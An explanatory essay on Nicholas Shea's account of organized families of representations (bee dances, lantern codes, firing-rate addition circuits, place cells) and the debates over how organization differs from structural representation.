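# Nicholas Shea on organized families of representations and the computations they support

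## What does Shea mean by an organized family of representations?

Nicholas Shea is a philosopher of cognitive science at the Institute of Philosophy, University of London. He works on mental representation, the idea that thinking consists of physical processes operating on inner items that have meaning. Shea (2023) argues in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure* that these items often come in families in which similar members stand for similar things, and that this organization lets a system compute with them.

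A *vehicle* is a physical state that represents something, such as ink on a page, the number of waggles in a bee's dance, or a neuron's firing rate (how many electrical pulses it sends per second). The *content* is what the vehicle represents. A vehicle is *tokened* when it occurs on some occasion. A neuron can fire at many rates, but only one is tokened at any moment.

One of Shea's examples is a bath thermometer that changes color with the water, redder for hotter and bluer for colder. The vehicle is a patch of color and the content is a temperature. Similar shades stand for similar temperatures, but it is harder to say what that similarity has to do with meaning. Shea's definitions are largely designed to find a position between two views. On one view, the likeness between two shades of orange itself represents something, as the gap between two dots on a map does. On the other, the likeness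 is a by-product of how the thermometer works and has no bearing on meaning.

### The theory of content in the background

A written word gets its meaning from the people who use it. Brain states cannot all get theirs that way, because an interpreter's thoughts would need explaining too. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls what determines a mental representation's content "the content question", and notes that it has no agreed answer. The book sets aside consciousness, beliefs and desires, and focuses on more basic processing, such as the moment-by-moment adjustment of a walker's stride on a crowded street.

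The theory has two ingredients. The first is a task, which is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own persistence has stabilized. The second is what Shea calls an exploitable relation, which is a relation between vehicles and the world that the system can use to perform the task. There are two kinds. A vehicle may *correlate* with a condition, as a neuron's firing rate may rise with the number of objects in view. Or a set of vehicles may have a *structural correspondence* with a set of things, so that relations among the vehicles match relations among the things. A vehicle's content depends on which of these relations the system exploits to perform its task.

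In the 2023 paper, Shea says that most organized families get their content from correlation. He adds to this scheme an account of how correlations can be systematic across a whole range of states without the states forming anything like a map.

### Lanterns, bright and dim

The term "organization" comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's paper "Senders, Receivers, and Symbolic Artifacts" (2017). He starts from a model of signaling that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. In that model, a sender can observe the state of the world but can only produce signs, while a receiver can act but sees only the signs. Useful communication arises when the sender's way of producing signs and the receiver's way of responding to them fit each other.

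Lewis's own example was the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston was to hang one lantern in the tower if the British army was coming by land and two if it was coming by sea, and Paul Revere would act accordingly. As Shea reports it, Godfrey-Smith explains organization by contrasting it with this code, which has none. The number of lanterns served only to distinguish the two signals. Two lanterns did not represent more of anything than one, and the reverse code would have worked just as well. To give the meaning of the system, one lists the two signals with their contents. In a *nominal* system like this, each vehicle is assigned its content separately, and similarities between vehicles have no significance.

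Suppose the sexton had instead used a single lantern and varied its brightness with the size of the approaching army. Similar brightnesses would then stand for armies of similar size, and the code would naturally be stated as a rule that assigns a number of soldiers to each brightness. Shea takes from Godfrey-Smith the observation that this system is organized even though a single light of a given brightness has no grammar and no meaningful parts.

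In his footnote on the term, Shea says he does not adopt two requirements that a later article by Ronald Planer and Godfrey-Smith, published in final form in 2021, adds to suit signaling between senders and receivers. The footnote does not list the two, but the article's definition makes it fairly clear what they must be. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) require that some relation among the signs in an organized system play a communicative role, and that receivers attend to it. In their example, an alarm call gets louder, roughly, as a threat gets closer. If listeners adjust their response to the loudness, the relation "louder than" plays a communicative role. If callers merely get louder when more agitated, and listeners react only to the fact that there was a call, the relation is present but plays no communicative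 role, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith class the system as nominal.

Shea does not require a receiver to attend to a relation among signs. Attending to a relation could mean comparing one call with another, or it could mean only that the response to each call depends on how loud that call is. Leaving the requirement out spares Shea from having to choose, which suits him because no receiver ever compares two signals in his leading example of organization.

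Planer and Godfrey-Smith also differ from Shea in recognizing a grade above organization, which they call encoding, where a precise rule links sign and world. For example, a threat at *N* meters might produce a call of 110 − *N* decibels. They classify the honeybee's waggle dance as encoded and reserve "organized" for its early evolutionary stages. Shea's "organized" requires a systematic rule, so it includes the systems they call encoded, and he calls the bee dance organized without qualification.

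### Vervets and bees

Nominal systems also occur in nature. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, which prompt them to look up, look down and climb, respectively. Each call correlates with its own type of danger, but similarities between the calls don't reflect any relation among the predators or among the reactions. To show how piecemeal the system is, Shea borrows the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's remark that the vervets could equally well have had one call, or thirteen, each with a distinct mechanism behind it.

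A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, with more waggles for greater distances to the nectar. The angle of the dance gives the direction in a similar way. A single mechanism in the watching bees converts the number of waggles in any dance in the range into a distance to fly, and similar numbers represent similar distances. On Shea's reading, though, a dance has no parts whose arrangement makes a statement in the way the words of a sentence do. Ruth Millikan, another philosopher of representation, disputes this. Shea uses the term *mere organization* for cases where a family of representations is organized but its individual members lack meaningful constituent structure.

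The word "mere" is needed because representations with meaningful parts can be organized too. "Layla runs" and "Layla sleeps" are similar sentences with similar contents because they share a part. The bee dance and the bright lantern are also organized, but no shared parts explain their organization.

Philosophers often call such families analogue, which can mislead because some accounts require an analogue system to be continuous, or dense, meaning that there is always a third representation between any two. Shea requires neither. Waggles form an organized family even though they come in whole numbers.

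### Why a lucky match is not enough

Shea says a system of representations can pair similar vehicles with similar contents and still not be organized. An example would be monkeys with thirteen alarm calls, each run by its own mechanism, where the deeper calls stood for the larger predators only by chance. A list of these calls and their predators would look just like the list for an organized system.

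Shea distinguishes two ways of thinking about a mapping. Taken *extensionally*, a mapping is just the list of pairs of vehicles and contents. Taken *intensionally*, it is the rule that yields those pairs. Two different rules can yield the same list, and a list can exist without any single rule that generates it. Shea treats organization as a property of the mapping taken intensionally. A family is organized if and only if a systematic function, stated for the whole family, specifies the contents of its members and has the effect that similar vehicles represent similar contents.

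If one of the thirteen mechanisms changed so that its call went with a different predator, the other twelve calls would keep their contents, because each call's content depends on a separate fact. The contents of the bee dances all depend on the same fact, the distance that bees fly per waggle. If that distance changed, the content of every dance in the range would shift together once the change became established in how the colony finds food.

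"Family" also has a technical sense here. The members of a family are mutually exclusive alternatives. Philosophers describe this as the relation between a *determinable*, such as color, and its *determinates*, such as scarlet or navy. A uniformly colored patch has exactly one determinate color. Similarly, each dance has one specific number of waggles, so only one member of the family is tokened at a time. Two bees may dance in the same hive on the same afternoon, but on the standard description of the case, no bee considers the two dances together, and the relation between them does not affect where any bee flies.

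Shea appeals to causes to explain why the content rule applies to the whole family rather than to each vehicle separately. According to many theories, a vehicle's content depends partly on what causes it and what it causes. In the bee's case those causal facts are general, because variations in the number of waggles cause variations in the distance flown. A theory that bases content on such facts will therefore tend to assign contents by a general rule. Shea calls this plausible and says that a proper justification would require a long digression on theories of content. His definition is precise, but whether a particular system satisfies it depends on what fixes content, so someone who rejected causal theories of content could reject his verdicts on the cases.

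### When a relation is itself a vehicle

Shea thinks a map has a stronger property than the bee dance, which some theorists have treated as a kind of map. A map is a complex representation whose parts are present together, and the spatial relation between two of its points represents the spatial relation between the places they stand for. Shea calls this a *structural representation*, which he defines as a complex representation in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things those vehicles represent.

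Shea's example from the brain is place cells, a group of neurons in the hippocampus whose activity correlates with an animal's location as it moves around. So far, the example involves only correlations between each cell and the place it represents, such as cell PC1 and place L1, or cell PC2 and place L2.

The same cells are also active offline, when the brain is working out possible routes. One cell activates another, which activates another, and the resulting chain corresponds to a path through the environment. Different chains can lead from the cell for the starting point to the cell for the goal, and by picking the shortest chain the system picks the shortest route. (Neuroscientists have many proposals for how the selection works, including some in which the process runs in parallel across the whole array of cells.)

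That method works only if, when one cell activates another, the two cells represent places that are close together. If PC1 activated cells for places scattered at random, a chain of three cells might correspond to a longer journey than a chain of ten, and the length of a chain would be useless for choosing a route. The calculation therefore depends on which cell activates which, as well as on which place each cell represents. This is why Shea counts the activation itself as a vehicle. PC1's activating PC2 represents that L2 is near L1. He uses "vehicle" broadly enough to include relations, and the relation he means is the activation as it happens in the chain, not the standing pattern of synaptic connections that makes it possible. He says only that the case is "plausibly" one of structural representation, but it is the clearest he offers outside ordinary maps.

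Nothing in the bee dance plays the role of this activation. Shea says that the similarity between vehicles in an organized family has "semantic significance", but also that in mere organization the similarity carries no content. These claims are compatible. The similarity matters to how contents are assigned, because the rule applies to a property, such as brightness or firing rate, so that nearby values get nearby contents. This does not make the nearness of two values a further representation with its own content.

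Suppose a neuron's firing rate represents a number of objects, and the number is half the rate. At 20 pulses per second the neuron represents ten objects, and at 22 it represents eleven. Because the same rule applies to every rate, rates that are close together always represent numbers that are close together. But a neuron firing at 20 pulses per second does not also represent that ten is close to eleven, and there is no second rate present for the first to be related to. Even when several such neurons feed into one another, as in the addition circuit Shea describes later, he denies that the relation between their rates itself represents anything.

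The possible errors show the same thing. If a place cell activated the cell for a distant place, the brain would represent the two places as near each other when they are not, even though each cell still stood for the right place. Each of two bee dances can be wrong about how far away its nectar is, but if both distances are right, there is nothing further for the pair to misrepresent.

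## How do organized representations make computation possible?

Suppose an animal has to behave differently toward flowers with 3, 7 and 11 petals. It could have a separate detector for each number, with no significant similarity between the detectors' signals. These detectors would amount to a look-up table, which works well as long as no other number matters. Shea contrasts this arrangement with a neuron whose firing rate rises with the number of objects in view.

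Shea credits organized families with three advantages that philosophers had already recognized. They take fewer resources to build, because one mechanism covers the whole range, whereas a piecemeal system needs a new mechanism for every quantity. They also extend to new cases. Even if no bee found nectar at 400 meters while the dance was evolving, a bee that finds some there today can perform a four-waggle dance, and the watching bees will fly the right distance, because their mechanism converts any number of waggles into a distance by the same rule. The animal with petal detectors has no way to represent a flower with eight petals. Finally, noise tends to cause only small errors in organized families. Firing rates fluctuate, but a slightly wrong rate stands for a slightly wrong number, so an animal choosing the larger of two piles of fruit will usually still choose correctly. An animal with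 a separate detector for each number can mistake 3 for 11 if a single detector misfires.

Shea adds a fourth merit, which is that organized families can be wired together so that the physical effects of some vehicles on others match useful steps between their contents. He says the existing literature had not recognized this as a merit of organization, although Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, had remarked that a system could use analogue magnitudes to compare or aggregate quantities.

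### Adding with three neurons

A physical device adds two numbers indirectly, by moving from states that stand for them to a state that stands for their sum. Shea uses the term *processing structure* for a system's set of dispositions to move causally from some vehicles to others. A description of this structure specifies, for instance, which firing rates cause which others, without mentioning what they represent.

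A processing structure is useful when its physical steps match sensible steps between the contents of the representations. A logic program achieves this by responding to the form of symbolic sentences. Given "if P then Q" and "P", it produces "Q", so true premises lead to true conclusions. The symbols need not belong to organized families, so computation does not require organization. Shea claims that organization provides another way to make physical steps match steps between contents.

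In Shea's example, one neuron's firing rate represents the number of objects in one group, a second neuron's represents the number in another, and a third neuron fires at the sum of the two rates. Shea gives no figures, but if all three neurons fire at 2 hertz (Hz, or pulses per second) per item, three items make the first neuron fire at 6 Hz and five items make the second fire at 10 Hz. The third then fires at 16 Hz, which represents eight items. If noise raises the first neuron's rate to 7 Hz, the third fires at 17 Hz, and the answer is half an item too high.

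Now keep the neurons, the wiring and the rates, but scramble the code. Let 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 Hz stand for 4, 1, 3, 2 and 5 items. Three pairs of inputs that drive the third neuron at 12 Hz show the effect:

| Input rates | Sum under the orderly code | Sum under the scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz and 10 Hz | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 4 Hz and 8 Hz | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 6 Hz and 6 Hz | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

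With the orderly code, a rate of 12 Hz in the third neuron always stands for the correct sum, but with the scrambled code it would have to stand for nine, three and six at once. Giving the third neuron a different code would not help, because pairs of numbers with different sums now produce the same rate.

Suppose all three neurons share a code in which a firing rate of *r* stands for the number *f*(*r*). The third neuron gives the right sum for all input rates *a* and *b* only if *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). The number must therefore be proportional to the rate, so if 2 Hz stands for one item, 4 Hz must stand for two and 6 Hz for three. A constant resting rate breaks this proportionality. If each neuron fires at 5 Hz when there is nothing to count, and at 2 Hz more for each item, then three items give 11 Hz and five give 15 Hz. On the shared code, the total of 26 Hz stands for ten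 and a half items rather than eight. The third neuron would give the right sum if its code allowed for two resting rates instead of one.

### The same wiring can multiply

A further example, which is not in Shea's paper, shows that what the circuit computes depends on the exact rule relating firing rates to numbers. Suppose that each neuron's rate in hertz is 10 times the base-2 logarithm of the number it represents. (Eight is 2 to the power 3, so its base-2 logarithm is 3.) Four items then give 20 Hz and eight items give 30 Hz. The third neuron, wired as before, fires at 50 Hz. That rate represents 2 to the power 5, or 32, so the circuit has multiplied four by eight. A slide rule multiplies numbers in the same way, by adding lengths on a logarithmic scale.

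The logarithmic code is organized by Shea's definition because one systematic rule covers the whole family and nearby rates stand for nearby numbers. The steps are uneven, since going from one item to two adds 10 Hz while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.14 Hz, but the definition does not require even steps. The code also tolerates noise, since an error of 1 Hz changes the product by about 7 percent. But no code for the third neuron would make the circuit an adder again, because four and eight items drive that neuron at 50 Hz, and so do two and sixteen, although the sums are 12 and 18.

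Organization alone does not determine which computation a circuit performs. Shea says that the use of the circuit "trades on the fact that similar firing rates correspond to similar numerosities". This is true under both codes, but the circuit adds under only one of them. It adds under that code because firing rate is proportional to number and because of how the circuit is wired.

Shea acknowledges in a footnote that the relation between firing rate and number is unlikely to be completely linear, but calls treating it as linear a harmless simplification for his purposes. It is harmless for his general claim, because organized families can also perform a useful computation with a logarithmic code, where adding the rates multiplies the numbers. If the code were only slightly curved, the sums in his example would still be roughly right. But the shape of the code matters when asking what a particular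 circuit computes. A researcher who knew only that the neurons' rates rose with number, and that the third neuron added the rates, could not yet tell whether the animal was adding or multiplying.

### Why the circuit is not a map

Maps and addition circuits both involve a match between relations inside a system and relations outside it. Shea distinguishes them by what figures in a causal description of the system. In a structural representation, such as a map, a relation between vehicles affects what happens next and has its own content. In the addition circuit, the causal generalization is that two input firing rates determine an output rate. The relation between the input rates does not itself figure in that generalization. The output neuron fires at 16 Hz whether the inputs are 6 and 10 Hz or 8 and 8 Hz, even though the difference between the inputs is 4 Hz in the first case and zero in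 the second.

Here the transition between rates matches the world, because going from rates of 6 and 10 Hz to a rate of 16 Hz parallels going from three and five items to a total of eight.

Shea says that the psychologist Randy Gallistel and the philosopher William Ramsey conflate processing structure with structural representation. He cites an older book by Gallistel, but a later chapter largely supports him. *Learning and Representation* (Gallistel 2017) defines a "functioning homomorphism" as a partial sameness of mathematical form between a system and the world, which the system exploits in dealing with the world. Gallistel's example is dead reckoning, in which an animal tracks its position by adding each new movement to a running total of its earlier ones. He concludes that this process in the brain is a representation because it parallels the animal's actual displacement. In Shea's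 terms, the addition is a process performed *on* representations, and the parallel between the two processes does not give content to any relation between vehicles. The disagreement is partly about words, though, because Gallistel uses "representation" for a whole system of signals, symbols and the operations on them.

In *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*, Ramsey (2009) distinguishes the inputs and outputs of computational processes from the data structures that serve as elements of a model or simulation. Shea acknowledges that Ramsey draws this distinction, and says that organized representations are closer to the input-output kind, but objects that Ramsey still treats two problems as one. The first problem is that a structure such as a map can match too many things in the world. The second is that a causal process can match too many computations, and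 only this one threatens Shea's claim about usefulness.

### The liberality objection

In *How to think about mental content*, Egan notes that on the standard picture of an adding device, a state carries information simply because a mapping assigns it a content. Egan adds that we want more than this. One reason is that mappings are easy to construct. According to the liberality objection, if contents may be assigned freely, any process can be said to compute almost anything, and calling a processing structure "computationally useful" is then uninformative.

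Suppose the first neuron in the same circuit fires at 1 Hz for each item in a left-hand pile and the second at 10 Hz for each item in a right-hand pile, with one to nine items in each pile. Each of the 81 possible pairs of inputs then produces a different total rate. For instance, three items on the left and five on the right give 53 Hz. A list can therefore assign any content to each total. If each total stands for the product of the two numbers, so that 53 Hz stands for 15, the circuit multiplies. If each total instead stands for the left number raised to the power of the right, so that 53 Hz stands for 243, the circuit computes powers, although the neurons do exactly the same thing.

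Philosophers have raised a more extreme version of this problem for theories of physical computation, on which even a wall or a bucket of water might implement any computation. Coelho Mollo's *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation* describes two ways to block it. The traditional way is to say that only systems with representations compute, which rules out walls but leaves representation to be explained separately. Coelho Mollo prefers to use a system's function to determine what it computes, without mentioning content, and then use computation to help explain representation. On a view like this, the three-neuron circuit could perform the same computation, a sum of firing rates, whatever its neurons represent. Shea uses "computation" broadly for any transition that is faithful to content, so for him what the circuit computes depends on what its neurons represent.

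Shea gives three ingredients of a theory, though he does not attempt a full one. One is that the similarity between vehicles must play a part in the system's actual causal dynamics. Similar values of the relevant property must have similar causes and effects, as similar firing rates do in the addition circuit. Two neurons may also fire at about the same time, but that similarity is irrelevant unless a later process responds to it.

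The vehicles must also stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as the correlation between a firing rate and a number of objects. A theorist therefore can't assign 53 Hz a content unrelated to what makes the neuron fire, or choose freely between the proportional code and the logarithmic one. If the rate rises by 10 Hz each time the number of objects doubles, the neurons have the logarithmic code, and it is a mistake to describe the circuit as adding the numbers.

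Correlation alone is not enough to make a code organized. In the two-pile example, 53 Hz occurs only when there are three items on the left and five on the right, so it correlates perfectly with a product of 15, as well as with a sum of eight and a difference of two. The demand on causal dynamics is needed to exclude the list of products as an organized code. On that list, 59 Hz stands for 45 (nine times five) and 61 Hz for 6 (one times six), so a later process that responded similarly to similar rates would treat 45 and 6 almost alike. To use the products, the system would need a separate response for each rate, which would make it a look-up table again.

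After applying these restrictions, Shea finally asks what functions the physical transition could compute given the contents that remain. For the original circuit, one answer is the total number of objects. But the input rates may also correlate with the objects' surface area, and the circuit could then equally well compute their total surface area. Suppose the objects are berries with a surface of 4 square centimeters each. The 6 Hz signal then correlates with three berries and with 12 square centimeters, and the 10 Hz signal with five berries and 20 square centimeters. The 16 Hz output fits eight berries and 32 square centimeters equally well. Shea allows that each further exploitable relation the neurons enter into will add another candidate, and he says that his restrictions come nowhere near determining a unique assignment of contents.

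The reply still holds despite that concession, because a limited set of candidates is enough to answer the objection that organization is trivial. A processing structure that can sum numbers or areas, but cannot compute an arbitrary function of them, has a definite use. Shea also points to neuroscience, where researchers routinely ask what computations a neural code is suited to. One code with a hexagonal pattern, first described in research on spatial navigation, appears to be used to represent more abstract properties too. He observes that the liberality objection does not seem to hinder such research. This is decent evidence that scientists can tell a plausible code from a contrived one, though it leaves open whether they use his three ingredients to do so.

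### From usable to used

The berry circuit is *usable* for summing number and for summing area, but an animal might be using it for only one of them. Shea calls what makes the difference "another deep question" and leaves it to the final theory of content. He expects that theory to determine which usable computation is actually in use, since the representational theory of mind already holds that transitions between representations respect their contents. He also says the system's task will greatly narrow the options.

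Shea's 2018 book offers a worked-out candidate for this missing part. It proposes that a vehicle represents the condition whose correlation with it plays an *unmediated* role in causally explaining how the system performs its task. His example is a toy that travels along a line to reach a power source. One internal component correlates with the toy's position and another with the position of the power source. A third registers the difference between the two, and a fourth converts that difference into a speed. If a lamp lights the line from one end, the first component also correlates with the brightness at the toy's position. Brightness would help explain the toy's success only given the further fact that it varies with position, so its role is mediated and the component represents position.

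In the berry example, this gives different answers for different animals. If a bird must bring back one berry for each of its chicks, the correlation with number explains its success directly, and surface area matters only because it correlates with number. If an insect feeds on a film of sugar on the berries, the correlation with area explains its success directly. The two animals could have identical firing rates and wiring, but the bird would be using the circuit to add numbers and the insect would be using it to add areas.

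The book also describes model-based fMRI, a way to test such proposals. For example, people might choose repeatedly between pairs of images while the chance of a reward for each image changes. Researchers work out which algorithms could produce the observed choices, then look for brain areas whose activity follows, trial by trial, the quantities each algorithm requires. Researchers could apply the same approach to the berry circuit by varying the size of the berries, so that number and area no longer changed together, and then checking whether the third neuron and the animal's behavior followed number or area.

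Even the book's theory does not always assign a single content. Shea accepts that the toy's second component may represent the location of either a power source or something worth reaching, because nothing the toy does or encounters distinguishes the two. Coelho Mollo describes a similar difficulty for theories that rely on biological function in general. A toad that snaps at small dark moving spots, which in its habitat are edible insects, might be representing an insect, food or a dark spot, and its success in feeding does not by itself determine which. Shea can rule out the dark spot because it explains the toad's success only through its connection with food. He thinks it is a mistake to expect an answer for finer distinctions that the system does not use.

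## Is organization really different from structural representation?

Shea's clearest biological case of structural representation is the chain of place cells that a rat's brain activates while planning a route. In *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, a review of his 2018 book, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp points out that a brain could use place cells to find routes in several ways, not all of which would support his contrast between organization and structure.

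She describes three designs. A *list* system records pairs of cells between which the rat has moved, such as L1→L2 and L2→L4. To plan, it joins pairs that share a cell into longer sequences, labels each sequence with a numeral for its number of pairs, and picks the lowest-numbered sequence that connects start to goal. A *replay* system reruns chains of cell firing from earlier journeys, cuts them where the rat met an obstacle, and splices them where they share a cell. It registers the length of each route as a duration and picks the shortest. A *spreading* system activates every cell that has fired with the starting cell, then every cell that has fired with those, until activity reaches the goal. It then switches off any cell with fewer than two active neighbors, which removes the dead ends, and the rat heads for the adjacent place whose cell is still active.

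The designs solve the same problem but have different weaknesses. The list and replay systems have to store candidate routes, so they can miss one or copy it wrongly. The spreading system searches everywhere at once but keeps no separate record of each route for later use.

Camp thinks only the spreading system works much like a paper map. All the marks on a paper map are present together, so moving one mark changes its distance from every other. If the rat's brain instead builds routes one at a time, it may have a series of representations rather than one representation with meaningful parts. Neuroscientists have not settled which design the rat's brain uses, so she concludes that Shea's main example, and therefore his contrast, is "not yet conclusive".

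Shea replied in the same journal that a structural representation does not have to be as holistic as a map. He counts the replay system as structural because it tracks how close two places are through one cell activating another and the time this takes. He agrees that the replay system should not be called a "cognitive map", a term he reserves for the spreading system. In his view, the list system is neither structural nor a map, because planning from the list does not involve one cell activating another, though that may have helped to write the list.

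Shea's 2023 criterion, that the relation must itself affect the processing and carry content, answers Camp's question about what the contrast is, but it does not settle what rats do. Shea accepts that the list system fits much of the data on place-cell replay. He also accepts the neuroscientist John Krakauer's objection, raised in the same exchange, that the evidence does not yet show conclusively that replay guides navigation at all. Rats might instead rely on a "successor representation", which stores predictions about which places tend to follow which. If they do, Shea would lose his best example from the brain, but the distinction would still stand.

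### Maley's case for a single kind

The philosopher Corey Maley rejects the distinction itself. Maley argues in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026) that maps and liquid thermometers represent in the same way, and that maps merely do so along more dimensions.

His argument starts from the idea of a *homomorphism*, a mapping from one set of things to another that preserves a relation among them. In a thermometer, higher temperatures go with taller columns. If the column moves in 1 cm steps from 0 to 100 cm, it has only 101 heights for a continuous range of temperatures. Many temperatures then share a height, but a taller column still always means a higher temperature. Maley considers an *isomorphism*, which requires a one-to-one match, too strict for this reason.

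Homomorphisms are easy to construct. If 0 °C goes with 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm, someone can invent an ordering of heights in which 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm. Maley excludes such cases by requiring the mapping to preserve the natural order of magnitudes, from less to more.

He gets from thermometers to maps by asking what the represented quantity varies *with*. The height of a thermometer's column varies with time, while the gray level in a grayscale photograph varies with horizontal and vertical position. The photograph preserves two kinds of order, because positions in it match positions in the scene and shades of gray match amounts of light. A simple floor plan preserves only the order of positions, since a dot marking a staircase is either there or not.

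Maley's category leaves some things out. A supermarket conveyor belt may stop when a carton of milk breaks a beam of light. Maley does not count this detector as analog or structural, because the beam is either broken or unbroken, with nothing in between. His boundary is roughly the same as Shea's boundary between organized and nominal systems. Shea draws a further distinction among organized systems, but Maley denies that it separates two types of representation.

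Maley discusses Shea's 2014 and 2018 work, but not the 2023 paper. He quotes Shea's earlier definition of structural representation and says his own account covers it. He also discusses Shea's requirement that a system be able to exploit the correspondence. If a mechanism can detect that one vehicle is greater than another, and the mapping preserves order, the mechanism can infer that the first represented quantity is greater than the second. Maley concludes that exploitability depends on preserved magnitudes.

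This argument shows only that an orderly code helps a mechanism that compares vehicles, which is less than he needs. Shea's distinction concerns whether any such mechanism exists, and bees are usually thought to have the orderly code without the mechanism.

Maley's treatment of place cells also has a factual problem. He says that nearby place cells represent nearby locations, so that the layout of the cells preserves the layout of the environment. Artiga (2026) notes in *Understanding Structural Representations* that neighboring place cells are no more likely than random pairs to represent nearby places, except perhaps within small clusters. The relation that matches nearness between places is the cells' tendency to activate one another. Maley could restate his analysis in those terms, since this tendency comes in degrees, but he would then rely on the relation that Shea singles out because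 the brain appears to use it.

Maley also sets aside the question of what makes something a representation. He aims only to say what type a given representation belongs to. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but Shea's distinction depends on the question Maley leaves out. Shea asks whether the *relation* between two vehicles is itself a representation, and one can't answer that while assuming we already know which items represent.

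### Two thermometers

In *Structural and Analog Representation*, a shorter statement of his thesis, Maley allows that someone might find examples that are structural but not analog, or the reverse. The philosopher Fintan Mallory gives a reason to expect such cases. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, he accepts that homomorphism is a better notion than isomorphism, because a system can have two vehicles with the same content. But he holds that structural representation occurs only when computations act on the relations between vehicles. Adding dimensions does not make a representation structural, since a medium can vary in many ways that no operation responds to.

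Suppose a greenhouse has one thermometer inside and another outside, each with a column that rises 1 cm per degree. It is 22 °C inside and 15 °C outside. A heater responds to the inside column and a frost alarm to the outside one. The inside column is 7 cm taller, which matches the 7-degree difference in temperature, but nothing responds to the difference in height. Now suppose the greenhouse also has a vent that opens whenever the inside column is at least 5 cm taller than the outside one.

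On Maley's account, the vent does not change the type of representation. He says that an array of thermometers spread over an area would be a heat map, so the pair was already a small heat map before anyone installed the vent. On Mallory's account, the pair becomes a structural representation only when something responds to the difference between the columns.

We can see what the vent changes with a test that Artiga takes from earlier work, including Shea's. We disturb the match between the two relations, while each vehicle keeps its own match with the world, and see whether performance suffers. If we replace the outside thermometer with one that rises 2 cm per degree and reset the frost alarm accordingly, the outside column stands at 30 cm at 15 °C, taller than the one inside. The heater and the alarm work as well as before, but the vent stays shut when it should open. Resetting the vent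 would fix the problem only by making it respond to a different relation between the columns.

So Mallory is right that the two arrangements differ. Maley can reply that they differ in computation, which he wants to keep separate from representation. A photograph in a closed drawer is still a photograph, although nobody is comparing its parts. That reply works well for photographs, because people's practices already give their spatial relations a meaning, but it is less convincing for brains. On Shea's theory, what a brain state represents depends partly on how the brain uses it, so a relation that nothing uses has no content.

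The vent also raises a difficulty for Shea. He denies that his addition circuit uses structural representation, because two firing rates simply determine a third. But one could describe the vent the same way, as a device in which two heights determine a position. And although the difference between the input rates has no effect in the addition circuit, their sum does, and having rates that sum to 16 Hz is also a relation between two neurons.

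Shea includes differences, along with sums and products, among the things brains calculate from analogue magnitudes, which suggests he would treat subtraction as ordinary processing of separate inputs. However, Artiga applies the requirement from Shea's 2018 book and counts as structural a similar comparison, which some insects make between a stored view of a landmark and their current view to return to food. The difference between the views indicates how far they still have to go.

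One possible solution is to ask whether the system has a separate vehicle for the result. The addition circuit has a third neuron that represents the total, so the relation between the inputs need not represent it too. A chain of place cells has no separate cell that stands for "near"; the activation of one cell by another represents nearness. Shea does not propose this refinement, and it would leave some hard cases, because we can often describe a device that responds to a difference as computing that difference first. His contrast is clear where nothing responds to a relation, as with the bee dances, but it needs refining where a relation is used in arithmetic.

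### One label, several notions

Some of the disagreement comes from the label. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, distinguishes four notions that philosophers have called structural representation:

- A structural *map* is a single vehicle whose parts are arranged like the parts of its target.
- A structural *simulation* is a computation whose steps mirror changes in the world, as when a shop's program subtracts sales from stock.
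- A structural *space* is a range of alternative states, such as the heights of a thermometer's column, whose order matches the order of what they indicate.
- Structural *dynamics* is a match in timing, as when a garage-door sensor switches on and off as objects come and go.

Three of these are close to distinctions Shea draws in other words. Structural maps resemble his structural representations, simulations resemble his computationally useful processing structures, and spaces resemble his organized families. Maley objects that it would be strange for one thermometer to count as many vehicles while a heat map made from many thermometers counted as one. Shea's notion of a family removes much of the strangeness. Only one of a thermometer's heights occurs at a time, whereas the points on a heat map are all present together and a user can compare them.

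Artiga doubts that any definition of structural representation can do what many philosophers want, which is to show that some brain processes, unlike simple detectors, are clear cases of representation *because* they exploit a structural match. He examines five increasingly strict definitions. The loosest admits a cell in a cricket's ear that merely switches on when a bat is near. Stricter ones require the system to use relations between vehicles, to have a component sensitive to those relations (Shea's condition), to perform varied mathematical operations on the vehicles, or to work offline. These exclude simple detectors, but Artiga suspects that the added features, rather than the structural match, then explain why the process counts as representation. For example, a rat planning a route is dealing with places it cannot currently perceive, and that alone is a good reason to say it has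 representations. The added features can also occur separately, so the strictest definitions may not pick out a natural kind.

Artiga criticizes the view that structural representations are the best proof that representations exist, and he lists Shea among its defenders. But Shea's contrast between organization and structure does not depend on that view. It requires only that structural representation be a distinct way of representing, and Shea already counts bee dances and simple detectors as representations.

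### Are sentences structural too?

Shea argues in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) that predication, joining a subject to a predicate as in "that orange is round", is not structural representation. Heemskerk and Piccinini disagree in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*. They say that the relation between "that orange" and "is round" can represent, or at least mirror, the relation between the orange and its roundness.

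One of Shea's arguments appeals to a regress associated with the philosopher F. H. Bradley. If a relation of "instantiation" joined an orange to roundness, then the orange, the roundness and the relation could presumably all exist without being joined. Something further would have to join them, and so on without end. Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that a theory of mental representation can leave this puzzle to metaphysics. Shea responds in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* that to be neutral about the metaphysics is to allow that there may be no such relation, in which case predication has no relation to represent. He adds that almost any system of representations has some relation-preserving mapping to what it represents, so such a mapping is not enough for structural representation in his sense.

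Shea's other argument is about generality. Once a rat's brain uses activation between cells to represent nearness between places, it can't use the same device to represent other relations between them, whereas predication can join almost any subject to almost any predicate. Heemskerk and Piccinini answer that such constraints come in degrees, and Shea partly agrees. A system might begin by representing specific relations such as bumping and pushing, then come to represent causation in general. Camp suggested to him that predication could have evolved by loosening the constraints on such a device still further.

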